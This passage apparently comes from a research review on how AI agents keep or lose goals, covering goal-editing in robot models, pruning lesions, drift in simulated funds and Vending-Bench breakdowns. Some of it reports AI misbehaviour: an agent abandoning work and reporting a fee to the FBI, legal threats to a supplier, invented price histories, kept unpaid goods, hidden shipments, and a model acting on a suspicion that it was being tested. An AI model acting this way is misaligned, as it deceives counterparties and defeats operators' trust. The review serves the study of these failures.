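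It also shows that the most effective edit may not be the most informative. Changing the channels for the box's route changed the next move as intended in 86.3% of trials, while changing some channels that hold only the next move changed it as intended in 99.7%. Those channels come just before the action, so they control it almost perfectly even though they don't contain the plan.

### Robots that receive a goal without an instruction

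A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, put five such models in simulated scenes with several possible tasks and replaced the instruction with filler, an equally long string of function words. They then edited the activations at one layer of the part that processes language and images, using the difference between runs with the true instruction and runs with the filler. The table gives the number of runs in which the robot completed the chosen task.

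| Model | True instruction | Filler | Filler and edit | Filler and random vector | Filler and another task's edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 139 of 150 | 12 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 | 2 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 46 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 86 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
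| OpenVLA-OFT | 30 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

For π0.5, the researchers added the same vector at every word of the instruction. The other models needed a different vector at each position, except OpenVLA-OFT, which did not respond to that either.

The four models that responded provide the clearest case of removing a goal and putting it back. The filler removed the robot's task but not its ability to do it, since an edit at one layer was often enough to make the robot do the task. The controls rule out the explanation that any disturbance of the same size would have worked. But the researchers made each edit from successful runs of the same task in the same scene, and they did not test whether an edit could override a competing instruction.

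Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested this on the original OpenVLA. They added fixed vectors to the model's representations of the instruction's words at layer 8 of 32, and the robot carried out a different task in 12 of 18 runs. This result comes closest to replacing a goal. Similar vectors at layers 12 to 20, and patches applied only once, before the model began producing its action, failed in all 158 runs.

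The late edits failed because OpenVLA produces each action as a series of numbers. A single patch at layer 16 almost completely changed the first number but barely affected the others, because the model could still use the unedited instruction when producing them. When the researchers patched every number at layer 24, the robot switched tasks in 15 of 18 runs.

Forbidding a task did not remove it as a goal. When the researchers told the robot *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 95 of 120 runs and completed no task in the other 25. A probe at layer 4 perfectly distinguished "not" from harmless extra words. This resembles the patients who could state a rule and still broke it, but OpenVLA may never have learned what "not" requires, since its final training on these tasks included no instructions with a negation.

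Information in language-model agents can also be readable but hard to edit. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could easily read how settled the model's choice was, but a steering vector produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, as often as a random vector. Arghal and colleagues patched single layers of their maze-solving language model in 456 runs and never changed its next move, but patching all the layers together always changed it. A failed edit therefore doesn't show that a network ignores the information, because other layers may also carry it and make up for the change.

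### A replaced goal or a replayed movement

Some of the models Grant and colleagues studied generate movements with a separate part, the *action expert*. The researchers recorded this part's activity during one task and inserted it while π0.5, one of these models, was supposed to be doing another. The robot's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the current one 99.6% of the time, as if the edit had replaced its goal.

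A test on a real robot arm suggests that inserting recorded activity makes the arm repeat a movement rather than adjust its behaviour to reach a new goal. The researchers moved the object from the recorded task 10–15 cm and inserted the recorded activity again. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air. Without the inserted activity, it went to the object's new position.

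Random vectors of the same size only made the robot worse at its own task. In simulation, they lowered its success rate from 95% to 30% on one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% on another, and its movements resembled the recorded task no more often than expected by chance.

### Random faults in navigation agents

Computer memory can also fail at random. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) simulated such faults in two kinds of agent. One had to cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding traps, using either a table of values or a small neural network. The other was a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles. The researchers either flipped random bits (the ones and zeros in which a computer stores numbers) or held some bits permanently at 0 or 1.

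A fault that affected only one decision did little harm on the grid, because the agent could correct a wrong move with its next ones. Faults that stayed in memory affected every later decision and lowered the success rate much more. Holding just 0.2% of the network's bits at 1 during training made the network learn noticeably worse, but holding up to 0.7% at 0 had a negligible effect. Most of the bits were already 0, and turning a 0 into a 1 can make a small weight very large.

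The researchers limited the damage by programming the agent to skip calculations with any weight well outside the normal range, which required no knowledge of its goal. The change doubled the success rate on the grid and increased the distance the drone flew before crashing by 39%.

The faults probably made the goal harder to reach, but the experiment was not designed to distinguish this from the agent losing the goal or adopting a new one. On the grid, the researchers measured how often the agent reached the goal square, not where it went when it failed. The drone's task was to fly as far as possible without a collision, with no set destination, so flying somewhere different would not have revealed a new goal. It seems unlikely that random faults would often make an agent competently pursue a different goal, since many weights would need to change in a coordinated way.

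The grid agents recovered from flipped bits after more training. The neural network needed about half as many rounds as the table to regain a success rate above 95%. Permanent faults were harder to overcome, and once there were enough of them, another 1,000 rounds brought no clear improvement.

The agent could recover because the rewards for reaching the goal square and the penalties for traps came from outside the damaged memory. They served the same purpose as the limits in Ashby's homeostat, which stayed fixed while the machine searched for new wiring. If a fault had also changed the rewards, more training could have taught the agent a different goal.

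## Language-model agents with weights or components removed

A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes, shows it the results and prompts it for the next command. Engineers often remove weights from the model to make it cheaper to run, and sometimes remove components from the surrounding program. Either removal can serve as a lesion experiment, though few engineers do it to study goals.

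### Compressed models that can plan but not finish

Engineers compress models in two main ways. *Quantization* stores each weight less precisely. For example, if a group of weights lies between −0.7 and 0.8, a 4-bit version can store only 16 values, spaced 0.1 apart, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. *Pruning* sets some weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also accounts for the size of the activations each weight multiplies.

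In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on their Agent Compression Benchmark to find out which abilities survive compression. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered scores by 1–3% for using tools and for writing workflows, which are plans that divide a task into ordered steps. It lowered accuracy by 10–15% on tasks where the model had to act over many turns, such as simulated science experiments.

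Pruning did more damage. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Both pruned versions lost two of every four weights.

| Version | Writing workflows (0 to 1) | Using tools | Arithmetic in long answers | Planning games completed | Tool queries completed | Science tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.44 | 70.0% | 61.3% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 12.2% |
| Quantized (AWQ) | 0.46 | 70.1% | 52.7% | 13.3% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
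| Quantized (GPTQ) | 0.44 | 71.0% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Pruned (Wanda) | 0.46 | 53.1% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pruned (magnitude) | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Small differences in the last three columns mean little because there were few tasks. For example, the rise in completed tool queries from 18.3% to 25.0% is a difference of four tasks out of 60.

The Wanda-pruned model wrote workflows as well as the original did, but it completed no task in any of the five environments where it had to act, though the original also completed none in two of them. The pruned model probably lost capability rather than the pursuit of a goal, because its arithmetic collapsed too. Even so, its behavior resembles that of the patients who could state a rule but not follow it.

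Long tasks also magnify small losses of capability. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without an error about 67% of the time. If its accuracy per step falls to 80%, it does so only about 1% of the time. An agent writes a workflow in a single answer, so the same loss would do much less harm to that task.

Some of the damage was to the model's ability to write commands. When the pruned model gave its plans as ordinary text, it scored 63.0%, compared with 67.0% for the original. When it had to write them in JSON, a format that programs can read, it scored 33.8%, compared with 66.7%. A model with this problem might choose the right action but fail to carry it out because the program receiving the command cannot read it.

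### Pruned agents that run out of time

Retraining can repair much of the damage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, pruned agents trained to do household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld or to buy products in a simulated online shop called WebShop. They removed channels, which are units in the layers that process each word's activations separately. With 60% of the channels removed and no retraining, an agent with 7 billion weights succeeded in 0.8% of WebShop tasks, down from 78% before pruning. With 80% removed, success fell to zero in both environments.

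In the most effective retraining method, the pruned agent wrote its own responses to situations that an intact copy had reached, and each word was judged against the intact copy's predictions. After this retraining, agents with 60% of their channels removed kept 99.2% of their original success rate in ALFWorld and 88.0% in WebShop. With 80% removed, they kept 80.7% and 79.9%.

In another form of retraining, smaller agents that had lost 60% of their channels learned from the intact agent's own responses. They got much better at predicting those responses, but between 87% and 93% of their steps in WebShop had a missing or broken command. This is a loss of capability and gives little evidence about what the agents were pursuing.

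A larger agent with 80% of its channels removed was retrained on its own complete attempts at the tasks. In ALFWorld, it succeeded on 49.8% of familiar kinds of task, compared with 76.2% for an agent that had lost the same channels but was retrained with the better method. Only 1.3% of the first agent's steps had a broken command, but 95% of its failed attempts reached the 50-step limit. Li and colleagues conclude that it could take valid actions but failed to finish the tasks.

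The agent could have stopped pursuing the goal, since it kept acting without finishing, or it may have pursued the task throughout but searched badly. Either explanation would predict that the same retraining method would work as well as the better one in WebShop, where tasks are much shorter, and it did. Putting the required object in front of the agent halfway through an attempt could distinguish the two explanations. An agent still pursuing the task should pick the object up, while one that had lost the task might walk past it.

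### Why a lesion needs a matched control

Suppose researchers remove a component with a million weights from an agent, and the agent's success rate on long tasks falls from 80% to 20%. Before they conclude that the component maintains goals, they need to compare this with the effect of removing a million weights at random. If random removal lowers success to 25%, the component matters little more than other weights. If success stays at 78%, the component matters more than most weights, but it may do so for everything the agent does. The researchers then need a check for general damage, similar to the one Schulz and Scheuber proposed for the devaluation test.

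In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set weights to zero in five small models and had another model check the responses for symptoms of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In one of the five, they compared removing whole components with removing the same number of weights at random, using three random selections. Removing whole components made the responses shorter and less varied, but the random lesions did not have the same effect, so the location of the damage mattered as well as its size.

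Dong and colleagues' results with pruned models support the same conclusion. Wanda and magnitude pruning removed the same share of the weights, but only the model pruned with Wanda could still write a workflow.

A matched random lesion controls for the number of weights removed but not for how much harm the removal does. Roll and colleagues therefore also compared lesions that produced similar numbers of symptoms. Lesions to attention, which moves information between words, still produced a different mixture of symptoms from lesions to the layers that process each word separately. The difference remained when the researchers matched lesions by how much they disturbed the model's predictions and internal activity. But the difference was between averages, and a classifier given the symptoms of a single lesion could identify which kind of component was damaged only about 55% of the time, when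 guessing would give 50%.

An undamaged model is just as necessary for comparison. On open-ended prompts, the average rate of repetition loops, stock phrases and off-topic answers was 33.4% in the damaged models and 32.3% in the intact ones. Someone who saw only the damaged models might conclude that the lesions had made them lose the topic.

Researchers can also search for damage that produces a specific-looking loss. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers silenced *attention heads*, the units that make up attention, until a model's retelling of Cinderella or its instructions for making a sandwich resembled the speech of people with a chosen type of aphasia. After one such lesion, a model wrote that it knew the story of Cinderella but could produce only fragments of it.

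Lesions aimed at two particular types of aphasia produced the intended type mostly in the answer that had guided the search for the lesions. On other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The damaged models still did worse in general, correctly answering a median of 4 out of 15 short questions, compared with 8.5 before the damage. Researchers looking for a goal component in an agent should test its removal on tasks they did not use to find it.

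Repairs also need controls. The researchers tried to undo 54 of these lesions by removing the matching direction from the model's activations. This ended the aphasia-like output in 53 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambled. Removing a random direction instead ended it in 50 or 51 cases. If an agent stops showing a symptom after an edit, the edit may therefore have replaced one kind of damage with another.

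### An agent without its stored plan

An agent's goal can also be stored in the program around the model, so removing part of that program could remove the goal without changing any weights. Arjmandi (2026) tested this in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* with an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The language model only makes proposals. Ordinary code records the agent's beliefs and accepts a claim only if a prediction the model made before acting came true.

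Arjmandi could switch off two components of the program.

- The *commitment store* holds the agent's current plan. Code brings the plan back at each turn, so the model does not have to keep track of it.
- The *join* repeats each active goal in the model's instructions, next to the objects that the goal concerns.

Arjmandi distinguishes two kinds of drift that these components should prevent. In *commitment drift*, the agent abandons its plan. In *binding drift*, it keeps the intention but loses the link between the goal and the right object. If removing the store caused only commitment drift and removing the join caused only binding drift, the result would be a double dissociation.

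An agent without a commitment store has no plan to depart from, which makes abandonment hard to measure. In every run, Arjmandi's code therefore worked out the plan that the complete system would have adopted, kept it hidden from the agent, and compared the agent's actions with this *shadow plan*. If the next step is to click the red square, an agent that clicks the blue square makes a binding error, while one that presses an arrow key has abandoned the plan.

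| Version of the agent | Binding errors | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without the join | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without the commitment store | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Without either | Undefined | Undefined |

Without the store, the agent departed from the shadow plan at essentially every step, with up to 394 steps to compare in a single run. Removing the join had no such effect, so losing a component does not always make the agent abandon the plan. A faulty run is also a less likely explanation, because the program automatically rejected any run in which its own error rates were too high.

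The planned double dissociation did not appear, because removing the join caused no binding errors. Arjmandi explains that ordinary code aims the actions, so these errors cannot arise in the way the join was meant to prevent. There was also no difference in a second game, which had more actions that needed aiming. The 0.00 for binding errors without the store is less informative than it looks, because each step receives only one label. If the agent abandons the plan at every step, no step can be labelled a binding error.

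Several other limits apply.

- The main result comes from one game with three runs of each version. Abandonment could be measured in only two of the three runs without the store, because the third never produced the material for a shadow plan.
- When Arjmandi removed both components, the agent failed in all four runs to form the hypotheses from which a plan could develop.
- No version of the agent completed a single level in 52 runs, so the experiment cannot show whether following the plan helped.

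The word "abandonment" also suggests more than the experiment measured. The agent without the store never saw the plan it supposedly abandoned, so acting differently from the plan doesn't mean it gave the plan up. The agent might have been pursuing the same goal by another route, or no goal at all.

Arjmandi therefore removed a plan from the system, but did not show that the model loses a plan it once had. The model's capability was probably intact, since its weights were the same and it followed a plan whenever the store supplied one. To test goal maintenance, Arjmandi could show the agent the plan once and then switch off the store. Undamaged agents can also drift from their task over a long run, so the comparison would need care.

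### A flooded memory and a goal stored elsewhere

Too much information can also interfere with action. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) built a simulated mining settlement in which five agents draw water, dig ore and haul it. The agents, which the paper calls minds, are fixed programs rather than language models. A separate public record lists the agents' duties, and the settlement's rules determine whether each action they attempt is allowed.

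Each mind has a filter that selects which observations enter its long-term memory. Removing the filter raised the average number of stored beliefs over a simulated week from 817 to 44,021 and reduced the number of actions that the settlement accepted from 16.7 to 5.7. The ranges did not overlap, though there were only three runs of each version. Minds that kept the filter but never forgot anything stored 1,149 beliefs and worked about as much as usual.

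The minds seemed to keep the same goal. They did less of the same work and attempted nothing that the settlement had to refuse. But they stored no beliefs about work they had just completed, whereas minds with the filter stored 12–18 in each run. The unfiltered observations may therefore have damaged their feedback on progress as well as their ability to choose the next action. Marsden and colleagues cannot say which part of the filter mattered, because they removed its limit on intake and its check for new information together.

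In another experiment, researchers killed the minds in the middle of a task and started new ones ten simulated minutes later. The new minds read their duties from the public record and completed their first action within another ten minutes. They never repeated work the old ones had finished. The goal survived the loss of every private memory because the system stored it in the public record, much as Arjmandi's agent kept its plan in a separate store.

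An agent can also keep pursuing a goal that has already been met. One component, called sleep, generated guesses from a mind's memories. In each of three runs, a mind acted on a false guess that a load of ore still needed hauling. The settlement refused because the load had already arrived, but the mind tried again more than 800 times during the week. Minds without the sleep component did not do this.

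The false belief came from sleep, but the minds kept trying because no part of them took refusals into account when choosing the next action. The repeated hauling was barely goal-directed, since it continued unchanged after it stopped achieving anything. When Marsden and colleagues replaced the minds with a language model, the model gave way in a dispute over a shared resource in which the original minds had retried about 41 times.

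### Modules an agent can do without

A *harness* is the software around a language model, including the model's tools, its instructions and the code that manages its work. Harnesses tend to grow as programmers add fixes. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) switched off each module of several harnesses in turn, then removed many at once, starting with those that seemed to save the least effort. They compared the effect of removing each module with the median effect of single-module removals on the same task. This comparison serves some of the same purpose as a matched random lesion, because it shows whether a loss is larger than a typical removal would cause.

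In one test, the OpenHands harness answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. It succeeded on 29.4% of the questions with all 27 modules and 35.0% with 24 of them removed. Part of this gain may be luck, since 35.0% was the best result among several pruned versions. Removing the last three modules as well reduced the success rate to 14.4%.

This drop could result from losing a necessary tool, so it does not show that the last three modules maintained the goal. The model still received the task and had the same weights. To find out whether it was still pursuing an answer, researchers would have to look at what it tried to do without the modules, such as whether it looked for another source when it could no longer search the web.

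The results also depended on the harness. A customer-service harness did about as well on retail tasks without its removable modules as with them. PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, did best with all of its modules, so how much a module helps may depend on the task.

Removing a module sometimes makes an agent do more work. Gao and colleagues point out that an agent without the module that helps it recognise a finished task may keep calling the model after it has finished, much as the Moscow patient kept shaking hands after the third shake. Such an agent would have reached its goal but would lack the feedback it needs to stop. Counting the model calls after the first correct answer would reveal this fault, which a test that scored only the final answer could miss.

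## Intact language-model agents that lose their task over long runs

Language-model agents can lose their task even when nobody has removed anything from them. The model's weights stay the same during a run, but the text it works from keeps growing. Before each action, the surrounding program gives the model its original instructions, followed by a record of what it has done and what happened. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). An agent shows *goal drift* when it moves away from the objective in its instructions as the record grows.

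### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At each step, which represented three months, the agent received a budget and traded stocks. The stocks that suited this goal differed from those that suited a rival goal, maximising profits, so the agent could not spend the same money on both.

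The researchers tried to draw agents away from their goal in two ways. The first was pressure, such as news of successful competitors or emails from unhappy investors, which gave the agent reasons to adopt the rival goal without instructing it to do so. The second was goal switching, in which the researchers instructed the agent to pursue the rival goal first, for example by maximising profits until the fund managed $5 billion, and then to switch immediately to reducing emissions. The agent had to check for itself whether the fund had reached the threshold.

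Let φ be the share of the available budget that an agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. The drift score compares this share in a baseline run, with no pressure or switching, with the share in the test run:

drift = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if the result is negative

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that invests only 60% in both runs has a drift of 0, because it was no worse at following the goal under pressure. A second score measures drift through inaction. After a switch, it takes the share of the final portfolio still in stocks that suit only the temporary goal and compares it with the same share in the baseline run.

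Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which newer models have long since replaced, and found that all four drifted to some degree. When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, drift under pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated drift under pressure. When agents had to switch goals, however, three of the four drifted substantially even with the reminder, and they drifted more after pursuing a temporary goal for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, in some of which it pursued the temporary goal for more than 90,000 tokens.

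Agents were more likely to leave old stocks unsold than to buy the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right stocks after a switch but kept more of the old ones as the temporary phase got longer.

### Agents that copy their own record

The instructions might lose influence just because they get further back in the text as the run continues. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Agents drifted much less than before, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell, so distance alone does not explain most of the drift.

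Agents might instead be continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. To test this, the researchers kept the messages the agent had received during the temporary phase but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless replies in the record. This shows that agents imitate their record, but not that imitation gives them a new goal, because an agent that copies gibberish cannot trade, and its unspent budget counts as drift under the formula. The models that drifted most in the original experiment also tended to drift most here, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

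In another test, GPT-4o mini, which drifted most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which drifted least, continued each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's record than after its own, while Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks, which it had never done after its own record. Most of these differences were not significant either.

A simpler experiment strengthens the evidence that models tend to copy earlier actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a record of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion weights, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, compared with 14% for the largest, with 27 billion. The researchers suspect that the habit comes from training models to predict text, since text often continues as it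 began. Further training on the rewards it received made the smallest model copy less, but did not eliminate the habit.

### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents copy their record, a model that behaves well alone might go wrong when it takes over from one that has drifted. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift* with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, most of which had resisted pressure well. These models are also now out of date.

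Menon and colleagues used a different formula, which scores the agent's investments at each step. If *S* is the amount in stocks that suit the goal, *M* is the amount in stocks that suit the rival goal and *T* is the total budget, then:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*

Under the newer formula, an agent with 60% in the right stocks and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The earlier formula would give 0.2 with a baseline of 80%, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. The newer score also returns to 0 if the agent corrects its investments, whereas the earlier score still includes past mistakes.

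When the goal was profit, all the newer models barely drifted over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them manage the fund for the next 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions that reasoned at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Every model continued the same run, so some of the results may depend on its peculiarities.

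Models could also be misled by the record of their own earlier actions. In another experiment, after an agent had maximised profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instructions to make low emissions the goal, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!"

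This resembles outcome devaluation, because the old action no longer serves the agent's goal. A model that keeps taking that action may be acting from something like habit, but it may also have missed the new instructions or taken 15 steps of profit-seeking as better evidence of what its employer wanted.

Resistance to drift doesn't depend simply on how much weight a model gives its original instructions when a later message contradicts them. Menon and colleagues tested this by adding a message that told the agent to pursue the rival goal. Qwen3-235B was among the best at keeping to its original instructions, yet it was prone to drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the later message, yet they switched goals reliably when the researchers rewrote the original instructions.

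Inherited drift was also much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in a queue. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure to treat the sickest first, only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Menon and colleagues think the simpler task may explain this, since sorting a queue leaves fewer choices than managing a portfolio. They also suggest that models may favour some values over others. An agent that moves sick patients up the queue could be acting on a preference from its training, in which case "drift" is a misleading word.

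### Knowing the goal and not acting on it

Some of the models that inherited drift could still name the right goal. In the longest goal-switching test, GPT-4o mini completed a 32-step temporary phase and 10 more steps before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift of 0 within 10 steps. Most of the others put new money into profitable stocks, as they should, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

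Qwen3-235B made the same mistake after its own temporary phase. It wrote that profit was now its sole objective and called two of its low-emission stocks "prime candidates for sale". It then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders", although its instructions were to reinvest money from any stock that was no longer among the best.

Schmied and colleagues measured a similar *knowing-doing gap* more exactly. They gave Gemma 2 27B a set of buttons with unknown average payouts and told it to choose among them using a standard method. The method scores each button by its average payout so far, plus a bonus that is larger for rarely pressed buttons, and selects the button with the highest score. In each of 64 games, the model had to make 50 choices, working out the scores in writing before each one.

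The model identified the right button in its reasoning 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of them it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The gap seems to arise mostly because the model explores too little. When the researchers made sure in a separate test that it tried every button at the start, it did almost as well as the standard method.

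Gemma identified exactly which button to press but failed to act on that decision within the same answer, whereas Qwen3-235B identified its goal and the stocks that served it badly but misjudged whether it was allowed to sell them. Clearer instructions would be more likely to help with Qwen's problem. When Menon and colleagues stated outright that the budget included money already invested, GPT-5-mini went from struggling to keep to its goal to keeping to it consistently, though most other models improved little or not at all.

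More reasoning may not close such gaps. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values they would encourage when advising someone with a dilemma, then had them write the advice. Three of the four wrote advice that matched their stated values less well when they reasoned step by step first. The differences were small, and another language model judged which values the advice expressed. But reasoning helped several models in the investment fund, so its effect probably depends on the task.

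These agents resemble the people with goal neglect, who could state a rule they were breaking. Both failed mostly by leaving something undone, and both sometimes improved when somebody made the requirement more explicit. The emergency-room results also suggest that agents, like people, are more likely to fail this way when a task gives them more to keep track of.

Goal neglect in people appeared in the first few trials, and a single correct response was enough to end it. Drift in agents instead depends heavily on what the agent has already done or inherited, and most of the newer models followed the goal well when they started with a clean record. People with goal neglect could also state the rule they were failing to follow, while agents in the earlier fund experiment often could not state the right goal. Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end of each run what goal they were following.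 After switching goals under pressure, GPT-4o mini named the wrong one in a large majority of runs, which looks more like adopting a different rule than neglecting the original one.

Another difference is that people in the letter task had to keep the rule in mind, while a drifting agent receives its instructions again before every action. The drifting agent also has not lost a stored plan, unlike Arjmandi's agent, whose plan he removed. The goal remains in the text throughout, along with dozens of examples of acting against it.

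### Breakdowns in a simulated business

Some agents stop doing anything useful. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to run. The agent had to find suppliers by searching the web, order goods by email, set prices and tell a second agent to restock the machine. Each job was easy, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its record, though it could keep notes.

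Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and every model had runs that went wrong, often for the same reason. A supplier would confirm a delivery date, and the agent would try to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. The agent would then decide that something was seriously wrong, when a person might have waited until the afternoon.

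In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily $2 charge continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. The program kept prompting it to continue its mission, and it replied that "the business is dead" and eventually sent empty messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, although the goods had arrived, and sent increasingly extreme legal threats, one of which gave the supplier one second to pay.

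An o3-mini agent broke down less dramatically. It wrote that it would advance to the next day but did not issue the command to do so, and it continued like this for about 1,300 messages. It still knew a sensible next step and had used the command correctly before. It resembled Luria's patient who said "I must raise my hand!" but did not raise it, though the agent's problem was that it wrote the command in the wrong form.

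These breakdowns began with a false belief, while the agents were still trying to run the business. Sonnet's complaint to the FBI would have made some sense if the business had closed and somebody was still taking its money. The agent lost its goal later, when it refused to do any more work. A few agents recovered. After hundreds of messages of despair, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

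The timing of the breakdowns suggests that a full memory does not trigger them, even though older messages start to drop out at that point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. The correlation between the two dates across nine models was only 0.17, but this is weaker evidence because it depends on one model. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even the higher correlation could arise without a full memory causing the breakdowns, if models that work slowly take more days both to fill their memory and to fail.

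The accumulated text may still harm performance. In another experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than those with a smaller one. Once an agent has been failing for long enough, nearly everything in its recent record is about failure. If models tend to continue the patterns in their own record, this could help explain why so few recovered, although Backlund and Petersson did not test this explanation.

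### How newer models do

Andon Labs, the company that created Vending-Bench, has since replaced it with a harder version. The new test lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's description, *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the money in the agent's account at the end. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, its September report *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for Claude Fable 5, *CEO-Bench* (2026).

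| Model | Average balance after a year, starting from $500 (to the nearest $100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,700 |

GPT-6 Astra's five results varied by only about $1,000 either side of their average, so none of the runs could have ended near zero. There is still room for improvement, as Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000.

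The agents that Andon Labs reported on in September, by contrast, still pursued the goal of making money, but did so dishonestly. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when dealing with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments.

An agent can also score low while still pursuing its task. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th. The model suspected it was being tested and remembered details of the benchmark from the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It seems to have run the business throughout, but too cautiously.

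Other simulations also point to weak strategy more than sudden collapse. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending test, compared five recent models with a program that followed fixed rules. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three of its runs. The other four models did not beat it in any of their 12 runs, so a few disastrous runs cannot explain their low averages.

Some agents become less active over long runs. In *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online shop, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 46 active product listings to eight, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed almost fully active for most of the year. Opus may have stopped attending to the shop, or it may have deliberately dropped products that sold badly. The number of listings is consistent with either explanation.

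A falling bank balance isn't a reliable sign of drift either. In Claude Fable 5's best run on CEO-Bench, its simulated company's cash fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days as the model spent money on customers and product development. The company finished with $12.6 million.

### Subtasks that displace a shared goal

When several agents work together, each can do its own job and still pull the group away from their shared goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. In its example, some agents search for the answer to a question and another verifies it. Caution is useful in a verifier, but this one keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, so the searchers keep revising and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

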